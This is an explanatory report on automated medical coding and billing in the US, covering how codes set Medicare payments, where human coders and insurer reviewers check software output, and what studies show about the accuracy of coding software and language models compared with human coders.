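# Human review of automated medical billing: its effect on accuracy, and who is liable for errors

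## How a medical bill is coded, checked and paid

Medical coding is the step in American health care that turns a written record of treatment into a bill. A doctor records the patient's diagnosis and treatment, a trained coder translates the record into standard codes, and an insurer pays an amount that depends on those codes. Hospitals now use software for some of the coding, and insurers use it to help decide which claims to refuse. Both usually have people check the software's output. How many errors those people catch depends a good deal on the stage at which they check and how much of the record they read.

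### From the doctor's note to the claim

Suppose a woman of 70 arrives at an emergency department short of breath. She has Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. The doctor examines her, orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, treats her for heart failure and writes a note. Some doctors use software to draft the note. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, describes "AI scribes" that record the conversation and produce a summary for the doctor to check. A coder then reads the note and the rest of the record and assigns the codes.

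Software may help with coding too. In computer-assisted coding, it suggests codes and a coder accepts, changes or rejects them. GAO reports that such tools are already widely used. In autonomous coding, which is newer, the software assigns the codes, and they go onto the claim without a person checking that record.

Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. It has around 68,000 codes, according to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). Federal law requires coders to follow the 121-page *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, and NCHS, the federal health statistics office. Under these rules, the doctor is legally accountable for the diagnosis, and whoever codes the visit should review the entire record. No coder can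 code a visit accurately if the doctor left something out of the note.

Each service on a bill gets a code from CPT, a set developed by the American Medical Association. An emergency visit gets one of five codes, from 99281 for the simplest to 99285 for the most complex. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *2023 ED E/M Guidelines FAQs*, 99284 requires "moderate" medical decision making and 99285 requires "high", and the time the doctor spent does not affect the code. The level of medical decision making depends on how serious the problem was, how much information the doctor had to weigh and how risky the treatment was. The coder has to infer that level from the doctor's notes, and two careful coders can choose different levels.

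The woman's visit produces two claims, one for the doctor's work and one for the hospital's nurses, rooms and equipment. Each claim carries a visit level. ACEP's *APC (Ambulatory Payment Classifications) FAQ* explains that Medicare has no national standard for the hospital's level; each hospital may use its own criteria, as long as they are consistent and track the resources it used. This matters for testing coding software, because the correct level for the same patient can differ between the doctor's claim and the hospital's, and from one hospital to the next.

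### What one changed code does to the payment

If the woman goes home the same evening, Medicare pays an average hospital $426.30 for a level 4 visit and $608.43 for a level 5 visit in 2026, according to ACEP. Her share is typically 20 percent, so the higher code costs her about $36 more.

The doctor's fee also rises with the visit level. Medicare adds up units for the doctor's work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance, then multiplies the total by a dollar amount. ACEP's *RBRVS FAQ* gives the work and malpractice units for 2024, and AAEM, another association of emergency doctors, gives the practice-expense units for 2026. The 2026 multiplier for most doctors is $33.4009, according to *CMS Releases 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), from the American College of Cardiology (ACC). These figures imply fees of roughly $116 for level 4 and $169 for level 5 before local adjustments,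 assuming the 2024 units still apply. Moving from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds around $235 across both claims.

Diagnosis codes justify the hospital's payment for a visit like this but do not set the amount. For some services, Medicare's software checks the claim for particular diagnoses that show the service was necessary.

If the doctor admits her, Medicare makes no separate payment for the hospital's part of the emergency visit. It instead pays for the whole stay according to its diagnosis related group (DRG), a category of stays with similar expected costs. *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the method. The DRG depends mainly on the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. Each DRG has a weight, which Medicare multiplies by a base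 rate. For operating costs in fiscal 2026, that rate was $6,753 before adjustments for local wages and many other factors.

A secondary diagnosis can raise the payment considerably. In a table of fiscal 2026 weights from the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services, heart failure has a weight of 0.5660 with no complication, 0.8490 with a lesser one and 1.2838 with a major one, or about $3,822, $5,733 and $8,670. If the only major complication on the woman's claim is acute respiratory failure, that code is worth at least $2,900 to the hospital. Many other conditions are also divided by complication. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026), which covers the fiscal year that began in October 2026, splits pneumonia into the same three levels.

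Upcoding is billing a code that pays more than the medical record supports. ACHI's *Medicare Hospital Payment Models* (2026), a primer from a health policy center in Arkansas, lists it as a weakness of Medicare's hospital payment. Upcoding is hard for the patient to notice because she owes the same deductible for a first hospital stay, $1,676 in 2025, whichever of the three heart failure groups the hospital bills.

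A diagnosis can also raise payments long after the visit. Many people get their Medicare coverage through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private plan to insure them. The plan's monthly payment for each member rises with the illnesses on that member's record. This practice, known as risk adjustment, is meant to keep plans from losing money when they enroll sick people. Heart failure coded this year raises the plan's payment next year, even if the woman never returns to the hospital. A plan therefore has a financial reason to want more diagnoses when it reports to the government and fewer when it pays the hospital.

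### Two checks with different employers

A person may check the automated work at two points. A coder may review the codes before the hospital sends the claim, and a clinical reviewer (a nurse or doctor) at the insurer may decide whether a claim or request meets the insurer's rules. A denial is an insurer's refusal to authorize a treatment or to pay some or all of a claim. Some denials come before treatment, because the insurer requires advance approval, called prior authorization. Emergency care does not usually require it, but a stay in a rehabilitation center afterwards may well.

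The coder works for the hospital or for a contractor that the hospital pays. A good check by the coder removes codes that the record does not support and adds codes that the software missed. The hospital has an interest in both, since unsupported codes expose it to penalties and missed codes lose it money, but the gain from adding missed codes shows up sooner, in that month's revenue. The clinical reviewer works for the insurer or its contractor, and can prevent a wrongful denial when software flags care that meets the rules. Some laws require a human decision at this point. However, the insurer keeps the money when a denial stands, and no one involved in either check works for the patient.

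Better hospital coding would not end denials, because many disputes are about medicine. Murphy and Anishchenko (2026), lawyers who represent hospitals, distinguish two kinds of dispute in *Protecting Hospital Revenue in 2026*. In a coding-based downgrade, the insurer says the hospital misapplied the coding rules, and a coder can respond by citing the record and the rules. In a clinical validation denial, the insurer accepts that the code matches what the doctor wrote but disputes that the patient had the condition. Their standard example is sepsis. An older definition, Sepsis-2, requires only an infection with signs of inflammation throughout the body, while the newer Sepsis-3 requires failing organs. An insurer that applies Sepsis-3 can therefore deny payment even if the hospital correctly coded sepsis from a doctor's note that follows Sepsis-2.

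Changing a single diagnosis can change a hospital's payment by thousands of dollars. American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note June 2026* (2026) describes a patient who spent seven days in the hospital with sepsis from a urinary tract infection. The Medicare Advantage plan removed the sepsis diagnosis and made the urinary infection the principal diagnosis, which cut the DRG weight from about 1.9 to 1.1. At Medicare's 2026 base rate, the difference is about $5,400, though the plan's own rate may differ. When an outside contractor handling the appeal asked for the medical records, the plan answered that it had neither received nor requested any. The contractor found that the plan had not substantiated its denial. If the plan's answer was accurate, whoever overruled the treating doctor did so without seeing the medical records.

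After the insurer decides what it will pay, the hospital bills the patient for her share. If the insurer refuses to pay, the hospital can appeal, absorb the loss or, where the contract and the law allow, bill her for more.

### Forms a check can take

In the most thorough arrangement, the software proposes codes for every record, and a human coder reads the chart and decides which codes are right. This arrangement is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. A coder who sees a plausible list first may look for reasons to keep it and never check for missing codes.

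Many autonomous coding systems send only the doubtful records to a person. Elion, which publishes buyer's guides to health software, says the hospital or vendor usually sets a confidence threshold, and any record that falls below it goes to a coder. A model described in ACEP Now (2024), a magazine for emergency doctors, shows the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The model predicts the level of an emergency visit. When the researchers set the threshold at 95 percent, 99 percent of its level 5 predictions were right, but those predictions covered only 57 percent of the true level 5 visits. Coders would still have to handle most of the other 43 percent.

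 A threshold does nothing about the errors a model makes with high confidence, because no coder sees those records before the claim goes out.

In an audit, a coder rechecks a sample of claims after they have been sent. Suppose software codes 10,000 visits and gets 300 of them wrong. An audit of 100 random records will find about three errors, which is enough to roughly estimate the error rate and spot a repeated fault. The other 297 or so wrong claims stay uncorrected unless someone looks for them.

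The least thorough check is batch sign-off, where one person approves a whole list of codes or denials at once. Approving records one at a time can be just as cursory. *What is autonomous coding*, a blog post by 3M, which sells coding software, mentions an organization that trained its emergency department coders not to review the software's codes if they met certain criteria. The coders still opened each record and clicked to accept it. A statement that a person approved every claim therefore doesn't show that anyone read the charts. The post also acknowledges that organizations disagree about what "autonomous" means, and that some use the word for any automation that reduces human review.

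### How studies score accuracy

Researchers score a coder or a system by comparing the assigned codes with reference codes, which the study treats as correct. Suppose the reference codes for one record are A, B, C and D, and the system gives A, B and E. It has found two correct codes, missed two and added a wrong one.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the assigned codes that are right | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
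| Recall: share of the right codes that the system found | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| F1 score: precision and recall combined | 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 ÷ (0.67 + 0.50) | 0.57 |
| Jaccard similarity: shared codes as a share of all codes on either list | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Exact match: whether the two lists are identical | no | 0 |

The same output scores anywhere from 0 to 0.67. For results over many records, studies often report micro-F1, which pools every pairing of a record and a code before calculating the score, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare disease counts as much as high blood pressure. Plain accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are right, is nearly useless here, because a system that assigned none of the 68,000 possible codes to this record would be right about 67,996 of them.

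A claim of "95 percent accuracy" means little unless it is clear whether the figure counts codes or records. GAO reports one developer's figure of more than 95 percent at a health system with five hospitals, but does not say what was counted, and adds that few independent studies exist. 3M calls 95 percent the industry standard for human coders, also without giving a unit. If 95 percent of codes are correct and each record has ten codes, only about 60 percent of records would be free of error (0.95^10, assuming that errors are independent), compared with 95 percent if the figure counts records.

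The first three characters of an ICD-10 code give the broad condition, and later ones add detail. In a Scottish audit that Dong and colleagues cite, coders got the main condition right 92.5 percent of the time when judged on the first three characters and 88.8 percent when judged on the first four.

Payment is a third unit for measuring accuracy, and the payment error can be smaller or larger than the other two measures suggest. In the example above, if C, D and E do not affect the DRG, the hospital receives the right amount even though the record scores zero on exact match. If E is a major complication that the patient did not have, the scores are the same, but the hospital is overpaid by thousands of dollars. Errors can also cancel out across claims. If a hospital bills one heart failure stay with a lesser complication the patient did not have, and omits the same complication from another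 stay where the patient did have it, its total revenue is right but both claims are wrong.

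## How accurate automated coding is before anyone checks it

An accuracy figure for coding software means little without a comparable figure for human coders. A hospital that stops using the software goes back to human coders, who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

### How accurate human coders are

Dong and colleagues report that UK coders were right about 83 percent of the time on average, with individual studies ranging from 50 to 98 percent. The Scottish audit mentioned earlier, which covers 2019–2020, falls near the top of that range, but under-coding still affected around 20 percent of common conditions. Coders can therefore score well on the main condition while missing many secondary diagnoses, which often determine the payment in American hospitals.

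Audits like these compare a coder with an auditor, but studies can also compare coders who read the same note. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, Amazon, September 2026) compared the diagnosis codes that two teams had independently assigned to 110 outpatient visits from a public collection of doctors' notes. One team had two people code each visit and settle their differences, and the other used a single coder. On average, the teams agreed on 73 percent of codes, measured by Jaccard similarity.

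Two more coders then audited every code. They judged 202 of one team's 225 codes defensible (89.8 percent) and 197 of the other's 228 (86.4 percent). The teams were coding short notes for a research dataset, and more than a tenth of their codes were judged indefensible. Removing those codes raised agreement only to 77 percent, because most of the disagreement was between codes the auditors accepted.

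Two coders each gave the same patient with constipation two codes, with none in common, and an auditor found all four defensible. The first coder chose "other constipation" and a code for not being vaccinated against Covid-19. The second chose "constipation, unspecified" and quadriplegia. A study that used the first coder's list as its reference would score the second coder zero. The choice can also matter financially, since quadriplegia is the kind of serious diagnosis that raises a Medicare Advantage plan's payments.

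### Coding style

Researchers usually treat such disagreement as error or random variation. Shing and colleagues argue that part of it is systematic, and call that part coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They write the task as p(code | note, ψ), the probability of a code given the note and the style ψ. ψ governs the choice among the codes that the coding guidelines allow.

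To measure ψ, the researchers score ten coding habits from 1 to 5, six for diagnoses and four for procedures. For "problem scope", for example, a 1 means coding only the main complaint, a 3 means also coding the other problems the doctor dealt with that day, and a 5 means coding every problem in the record. A language model reads 150 coded records from one source, scores the habits that appear in them and averages the scores. The researchers turn the averages into written instructions, which they place before each new note. The coding model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, needs no retraining.

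Across 1,093 test records from five sources, instructions that matched each source's coding style raised the average F1 score for diagnosis codes from 0.42 to 0.56. The largest gain, from 0.29 to 0.55, came on outpatient notes from several hospitals whose existing codes covered little beyond the main complaint. Opus 4.8 had apparently been assigning too many codes for that source, because just telling it to code as little as possible raised F1 to 0.51. Telling it to code as much as possible lowered F1 on all five sources, by 0.10 to 0.21. Four ways of prompting the model scored between 0.39 and 0.49 without style instructions and between 0.52 and 0.56 with them, so the choice of method mattered less when the model had a style to follow.

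The technique failed on inpatient records, where F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46. Shing and colleagues suspect the problem was their scale, which they designed around outpatient visits averaging 2.3 codes each. Inpatient stays averaged 14.5, and the inpatient profile was already so near the top of the scale that there was little room to steer the model further. Coding style also may not have been the main problem. The hospital's coders had worked from the full inpatient record, but the model had only the discharge summary, and instructions about coding habits cannot supply facts missing from that summary.

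The ten habits also do not explain the disagreement that the study starts from, because the two teams that coded the same 110 visits have nearly identical average profiles. A higher score means that the model's codes came closer to the source's, not that they were more correct. The researchers acknowledge that some of the habits approach the limits of the rules. Their example is coding a diagnosis that the doctor recorded only as probable, which American rules do not allow for outpatients.

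Still, the shared visits allow a fairly direct comparison with people. Measured against the two teams' codes, Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.46 to 0.48 without style instructions and 0.66 to 0.70 with them. The teams' 73 percent agreement with each other corresponds to an F1 between 0.73 and 0.84. With the right instructions, the model agreed with each team almost as closely as the teams agreed with each other.

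### Codes from memory and codes from a list

Language models did much worse two years earlier. In 2024 Soroush and colleagues, at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested several models on producing codes without any reference material. Exact matches ranged from 1.2 to 45.9 percent, according to *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes from operative reports* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2025). This result is a poor guide to software that can look codes up, because it describes the models of that time working from memory, but people still cite it as evidence that language models can't code.

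Newer language models are still unreliable when they recall codes from memory. A model generates a code a few characters at a time, so it can produce one that looks plausible but doesn't exist. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, on hospital discharge summaries. The codes came from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that hospitals use in records but not on bills. When the models couldn't look codes up, between 11 and 19 percent of the codes they produced did not exist. When they had to choose from a list of five candidates, GPT-5.2 produced no nonexistent codes and the Claude models produced one each.

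The lookup did not make the remaining codes correct. F1 was between 0.19 and 0.23 with the list, against 0.44 to 0.61 in the best setup without it. A model that must choose from five candidates will be wrong whenever the correct code isn't one of them. These F1 scores are less trustworthy than the count of nonexistent codes, because the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product to help build the reference codes. They acknowledge that this favors their own system. Anyone can check whether a code exists by looking at the official list.

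A simple filter can catch a nonexistent code before the claim goes out, but it will pass a real code for the wrong condition.

*Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes* describes a 2025 Mount Sinai test of a better kind of lookup, using nine models and 500 emergency visits. Each model first described the diagnosis in plain words. A search then found the ten most similar descriptions in a database of more than a million hospital records, along with how often each diagnosis occurred, and the model chose from those. Emergency physicians and two separate AI systems graded the codes without knowing whether they came from a model or from the treating clinician. Every model did better with the lookup step, and in many cases the models' codes were graded higher than the physicians'. Small, freely available models also did well.

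The study compared the method with physicians, who are not trained coders, and covered only the primary diagnosis of patients who went home from the emergency department. Diagnosis codes don't set the payment for those visits, so better codes would improve the hospital's data more than they would change its bills. Mount Sinai presents the method as support for human oversight and notes that it is not approved for billing.

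### Whole hospital stays

Inpatient coding is harder because the records are long, a stay can need a dozen or more codes, and the choice of principal diagnosis largely decides the payment. The best evidence on how software performs alone in real use comes from a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, which began using its own coding software in February 2023. The software was an older kind of neural network, trained on about 110,000 of the hospital's discharge summaries from 2019 and 2020. *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's codes with the coder's final codes for 2,632 stays.

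The software's full set of diagnosis codes matched the coder's in 10.6 percent of cases in February, 18.3 percent in March and 19.8 percent in April. But the share of cases in which it missed the coder's primary diagnosis also rose, from about 28 percent in February to about 39 percent in April. The researchers left out every stay that involved a coded procedure, which made the sample easier than the hospital's usual work.

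Without the coder, the hospital would have billed too little in 11 departments. Taiwan pays by DRG, much as Medicare does, and in those departments the average DRG weight was significantly lower from the software's codes than from the coder's. In neurosurgery, the software's average was 0.53 and the coder's was 0.68. In rehabilitation, they were 0.85 and 1.21. The software's average was significantly higher in one department. Most of the others showed no significant difference, although averages can match even when some bills are too high and others too low.

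Some coding failures came from how doctors write. In cardiovascular surgery, the software failed to code the main diagnosis in half of the 24 cases. Surgeons had pasted test results into the space for the discharge diagnosis, listed conditions they had treated earlier, or left out which part of an artery was affected. When the part of the artery was missing, no coder could have chosen the right code from the summary.

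Newer systems still rarely get all of a chart's codes right. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates a human coder's steps. It finds the conditions in the note, looks them up in the index, checks each code against the official rules, and settles conflicts between codes. The researchers tested it with several language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on hospital charts in which people had linked each code to the evidence for it. Every version that chose from about a thousand possible codes matched the full list of codes in about 2 percent of charts. So did PLM-ICD, a 2022 program trained on records from the same hospital. They concluded that no existing approach was ready to replace coders.

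The 2 percent match rate overstates how inaccurate the coding was, because a single wrong code makes a long list count as a mismatch. The F1 scores were also low, at 0.48 for PLM-ICD and 0.43 for the best version of the new system.

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (September 2026) tested the same two systems again with stronger language models and added a third design, in which the model determines when to search the code index or consult the guidelines. They used discharge summaries from a single American hospital and split the codes by how often they appear there. The table gives F1 scores for PLM-ICD and for the third design and "Code Like Humans", both running on Claude Opus 4.6.

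| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Rare codes, injury subset | Common codes, injury subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Code Like Humans | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model chooses its own steps | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

PLM-ICD learned from past records, so it does well on common codes but badly on those that rarely appeared in the records. The language models can look up codes that are new to them. "Code Like Humans" more than doubled PLM-ICD's score on rare codes. The software's score on rare codes fell from 0.56 to 0.34 when GPT-5.2 replaced Opus 4.6, so a result with one model is weak evidence of how the same software will perform with another.

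The last two columns cover injuries and their causes. A patient who breaks a wrist falling on the stairs at home may need one code for the fracture, another for the fall and a third for the place. The guidelines call for the third code, though the note may give little hint that it is needed. "Code Like Humans" follows a fixed order of steps and almost never found these companion codes. The models did better when they could choose their own steps, but 66 to 86 percent of the codes they missed never came up in their searches.

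The same study shows that a rule against nonexistent codes still leaves many errors. In the third design, the software rejects any code that the model has not already found in the official index. Under this rule, 56 percent of the codes that Opus 4.6 submitted were right. Most of the wrong ones were real codes that the model had looked up and checked before submitting them.

These scores probably understate what the newest models can do. The most recent model tested was Opus 4.8, in the Amazon study, and developers have since released stronger ones. Yock and colleagues warn that newer releases may change their results. Even so, Opus 4.8 without style instructions scored only 0.49 on Amazon's inpatient test records, about the same as PLM-ICD's 0.50.

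### Surgical reports

Procedure codes are a separate problem because the right one can depend on billing details that the medical note doesn't contain. *LearnActCoder* (2026) describes a coding pipeline that reached an average F1 of 0.41 on diagnosis codes for 500 hospital records, but only 0.13 on procedure codes from the same source. Reports of operations are a more promising starting point because the surgeon describes what was done in a single document.

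At University Hospital Leipzig, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and a version of GPT adapted for medical coding on 100 reports of surgery for meningioma, a tumor in the lining of the brain. They rated coding "sufficient" if it included the right codes for the operation and the surgical approach and only codes that the report supported. "Optimal" coding also had to include every extra code that applied, such as those for nerve monitoring.

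The hospital's coders reached the sufficient standard in 100 percent of cases and the surgeons in 99 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-4o and 89 percent for the adapted version. On optimal coding, the coders scored 94 percent, the adapted version 83 percent and the surgeons 69 percent. The surgeons' errors were mostly forgetting to code nerve monitoring, which costs the hospital money but doesn't make the bill false. The models more often used a wrong code for the operation itself. A typical mistake was billing for a skull repair because the report described in detail how the surgeon put the patient's own bone back.

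In August and September 2025, the same group tested GPT-5, varying only the material it received with each report (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*). With no extra material, GPT-5 coded 44 percent of reports correctly. Adding the 662-page official code catalogue reduced the number of mistakes but did not change the share of correct reports. A short set of rules on when to use the most common codes raised that share to 79 percent, and a list of phrases from 50 earlier reports raised it to 70 percent. With all three, GPT-5 coded 86 percent of reports correctly.

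This fits the Amazon result quite well. The catalogue gave GPT-5 the list of codes that exist, and the rules and phrases showed how coders apply them. However, the benchmark was the hospital's own final coding, and the phrases came from that hospital's earlier reports, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5 learning Leipzig's coding habits. The task was also very narrow, covering one operation at one hospital, and a hospital would need a similar set of rules for each kind of surgery.

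The most widely quoted comparison of general and specialized AI, published in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* in July 2026, covers 120 reports of plastic and reconstructive surgery. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026), an article on a website for medical coders, describes the method and the full results. Two surgeons and two senior billing specialists agreed on the reference codes. A report counted as correct only if every procedure code matched, with none missing or added.

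| Who or what coded the reports | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All 120 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| Professional coders from an outside firm | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ProCode, trained on about 55,000 surgical reports | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

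Six of the study's eight authors are affiliated with ProCode, Inc., which sells the winning product, and the test reports came from the company's own data. Later that month the company announced a $10 million funding round led by the investment firm Health Velocity Capital. In *Procode Secures $10M to Scale AI-Powered Surgical Revenue Cycle Management*, a trade press report on the deal, Pennic (2026) presents the 86.7 percent against the coders' 42.5 percent as favorable to the company.

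The study's scoring ignored the order of the codes and their modifiers, both of which matter on a real claim. Modifiers are short additions to a procedure code that can show, for example, that the surgeon operated on the left side. According to HCC Buddy, they are the part of surgical coding most likely to cause a denial. A claim scored as correct in this study could therefore still be denied.

The coders' 42.5 percent also needs careful interpretation. They worked through each report once and could not ask the surgeon questions, although coders do so in practice. All-or-nothing scoring also lowers everyone's figures. If a report needs four codes and errors are independent, a coder who gets each code right 69 percent of the time will get the full list right about 22.5 percent of the time. A panel that agrees on one answer may also mark another defensible answer wrong, as the two teams in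 the Amazon study would have done with each other's answers.

None of this explains why ProCode did so much better than the general models under the same rules. Training on tens of thousands of similar reports very likely helped, just as the rules and phrases helped GPT-5 in Leipzig. It is unknown how much of the gap would remain at a hospital with no connection to the company. The company's involvement casts less doubt on the general models' results. On the simplest reports, GPT-5 nearly matched the professional coders, coding 25 of 40 correctly to their 26.

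### When the coder's own codes are the reference

Many of these studies score software against codes that a coder assigned during ordinary work, so the software cannot score higher than the coder. Suppose a coder and a program each assign one code to each of the same 100 records, and the coder gets 90 right while the program gets 95 right. If the coder's answers are the reference codes, the coder scores 100 by definition. The program, though more accurate, scores between 85 and 95, and it can reach 95 only by repeating five of the coder's mistakes.

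The Kaohsiung comparison uses a less strict version of this design. When the coder and the software disagreed on the primary diagnosis, a coder went back to the record and could accept the software's answer. But an error that both made would not have shown up as a disagreement. Lu and colleagues give the coders' error rate as 1.9 percent, or 50 of 2,632 cases. That figure isn't comparable to the software's match rate of 11 to 20 percent, because it counts only errors that people noticed, while the match rate treats every difference from the coder's list as a miss.

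There is also a bias in the software's favor, because the Kaohsiung coders saw its suggestions before they settled on the final codes. If they sometimes accepted a wrong code they would not have chosen themselves, that code became part of the reference and was counted as correct. The match rate may therefore be too high or too low, and the study's data can't show which.

Public benchmarks have related faults. Much of the research on inpatient coding relies on MIMIC, a collection of records from one American hospital, and treats its codes as correct. Yock and colleagues point out that some of those codes are for conditions the note never mentions. Dong and colleagues add that an earlier version of the collection may leave out many codes that belong there. Both kinds of error lower the score of software that reads the note correctly.

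The Amazon audit, in which auditors rejected 31 of one team's 228 codes, gives an idea of the size of the effect. A perfect system that found the other 197 and added nothing would score an F1 of about 0.93 against that team's list. Differences in style would lower the score further, perhaps by a lot.

Using software to write the reference codes creates a similar problem. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, raised the F1 of Meta's Llama 3-70B on diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70 with additional training. Their test notes were artificial. A program picked a code, a language model wrote a note to match, and an automated process labeled the note with its final codes. Clinical experts reviewed a subset. The improvement shows that Llama learned to reproduce the automated labels on notes with few of the gaps and pasted-in test results that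 caused problems for the software in Kaohsiung.

Having someone judge the human's and the software's codes together, without knowing which is which, avoids these problems. Mount Sinai's 2025 study did this, though only for one diagnosis per visit and partly with AI systems as judges. Amazon's auditors judged the two human teams' codes but not those of Opus 4.8, so some codes that counted against the model may have been as defensible as the ones the auditors accepted from people.

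## Experiments that add a human coder

A coder's check reduces errors only if the software and the coder together get more codes right than the software alone. Few trials make that comparison. Most test whether the software helps coders, by comparing coders who have it with coders who don't.

Suppose coders choose the right code 75 percent of the time on their own, and 85 percent of the time with software that is right 90 percent of the time. A hospital would send out more correct claims by using the software alone. But the usual trial, which compares coders with and without the software, would report a gain of ten points, and the hospital might take that as a reason to keep the coders. These numbers are invented, but several studies outside coding have found the same pattern in doctors.

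### Trials against unaided coders

Easy-ICD is a Norwegian tool that reads a hospital note and suggests five to seven diagnosis codes. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested it with 15 people in Norway and Sweden, 11 of whom had more than five years' coding experience. Each coded 20 notes from a Swedish department for digestive diseases. Nine people coded ten long notes unaided and then ten short ones with the tool. The other six used the tool only for the long notes.

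| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes: median time | 270 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Long notes: coded correctly | 56 of 90 (62%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Short notes: median time | 102 seconds | 119 seconds |
| Short notes: coded correctly | 36 of 60 (60%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

The researchers estimated that the tool saved 123 seconds, or 46 percent, on long notes. This figure is the typical difference between an aided and an unaided note, and it is smaller than the gap between the two medians. The tool saved no time on short notes. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant, and the uncertainty is wide. On long notes, the results are consistent with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 20.

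The two groups also differed in nationality, which may have affected their coding times. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long notes without the tool were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who had it. Most Norwegians can read Swedish, but if reading it slowed them down, the trial would overstate the time saved on long notes and hide any saving on short ones.

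Combining the two halves avoids this problem, because the results with and without the tool then come from the same 15 people. They coded 103 of 150 notes (69 percent) correctly with the tool and 92 of 150 (61 percent) without it. A difference of 11 notes could easily be due to chance.

The trial's software logged every suggestion and whether the participant accepted it, data that could have shown more about the coder's contribution. In the protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), the researchers planned to examine how often coders adopt wrong suggestions and hoped for up to 30 participants. The published results include neither that analysis nor a score for the tool alone on the same 20 notes. The tool's F1 of 0.88 comes from a separate test of its top five predictions.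 The trial covered only codes for digestive diseases, and one senior coder supplied most of the reference codes.

An earlier Taiwanese study found almost the opposite, with better accuracy and no time saved. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), eight coders at a hospital near Taipei coded one set of records unaided and then a different set with suggested codes. A ninth coder, the most experienced, supplied the reference codes. The median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time per record went from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

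The individual scores are more informative than the medians. With the software, the coder who did worst alone rose from 0.65 to 0.89, and another rose from 0.77 to 0.98. Two of the eight scored slightly lower with it, including the best unaided coder, who fell from 0.98 to 0.95. With so few records, either drop could be due to chance. All eight worked unaided first, so practice or an easier second set of records could explain part of the overall gain.

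On diagnosis codes, the software alone had an F1 of 0.715, and coders using it had an F1 of 0.922. The difference doesn't measure the coders' contribution, because the 0.715 comes from another hospital's records, scored against that hospital's codes. Chen and colleagues did not report how the software did alone on the records that the eight coders saw.

A Chinese experiment had a better design, because the same coders worked on the same records with and without help. In *MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), two novice coders and two with two to five years' experience coded 100 records three times, with three weeks between rounds so that they would forget the records. In one round they used MKE-Coder, which suggests codes and shows the passages in the record that support them. In another they used an older program called MSMN, and in the third they worked without software. Two senior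 coders set the reference codes.

Compared with working unaided, using MKE-Coder raised the novices' accuracy by 8.65 percent and the more experienced pair's by 3.35 percent. Both pairs also worked more than a third faster. MSMN barely improved the experienced pair's accuracy and gave the novices only a small part of the gain they got from MKE-Coder. So the quality of the suggestions mattered a good deal, at least for these four people. On a much larger test set, MKE-Coder alone was right 74 percent of the time and MSMN 69 percent. The study gives no figure for either program alone on the 100 records.

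The largest trial took place at a hospital in Kaohsiung from October to December 2024. In *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten certified coders do their normal work either by hand or with one of three AI programs, changing the method each week. The analysis covers 10,688 records. All three programs reduced the average time per record.

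The abstract says that the software saved time "while maintaining accuracy", but the trial's outcomes were coding time and the coders' satisfaction. The researchers do not compare the accuracy of the codes that coders chose with and without the software. The F1 scores they report are for the programs alone, apparently measured against the codes that the coders saved, so the scores have the same weakness as the earlier comparison from Kaohsiung.

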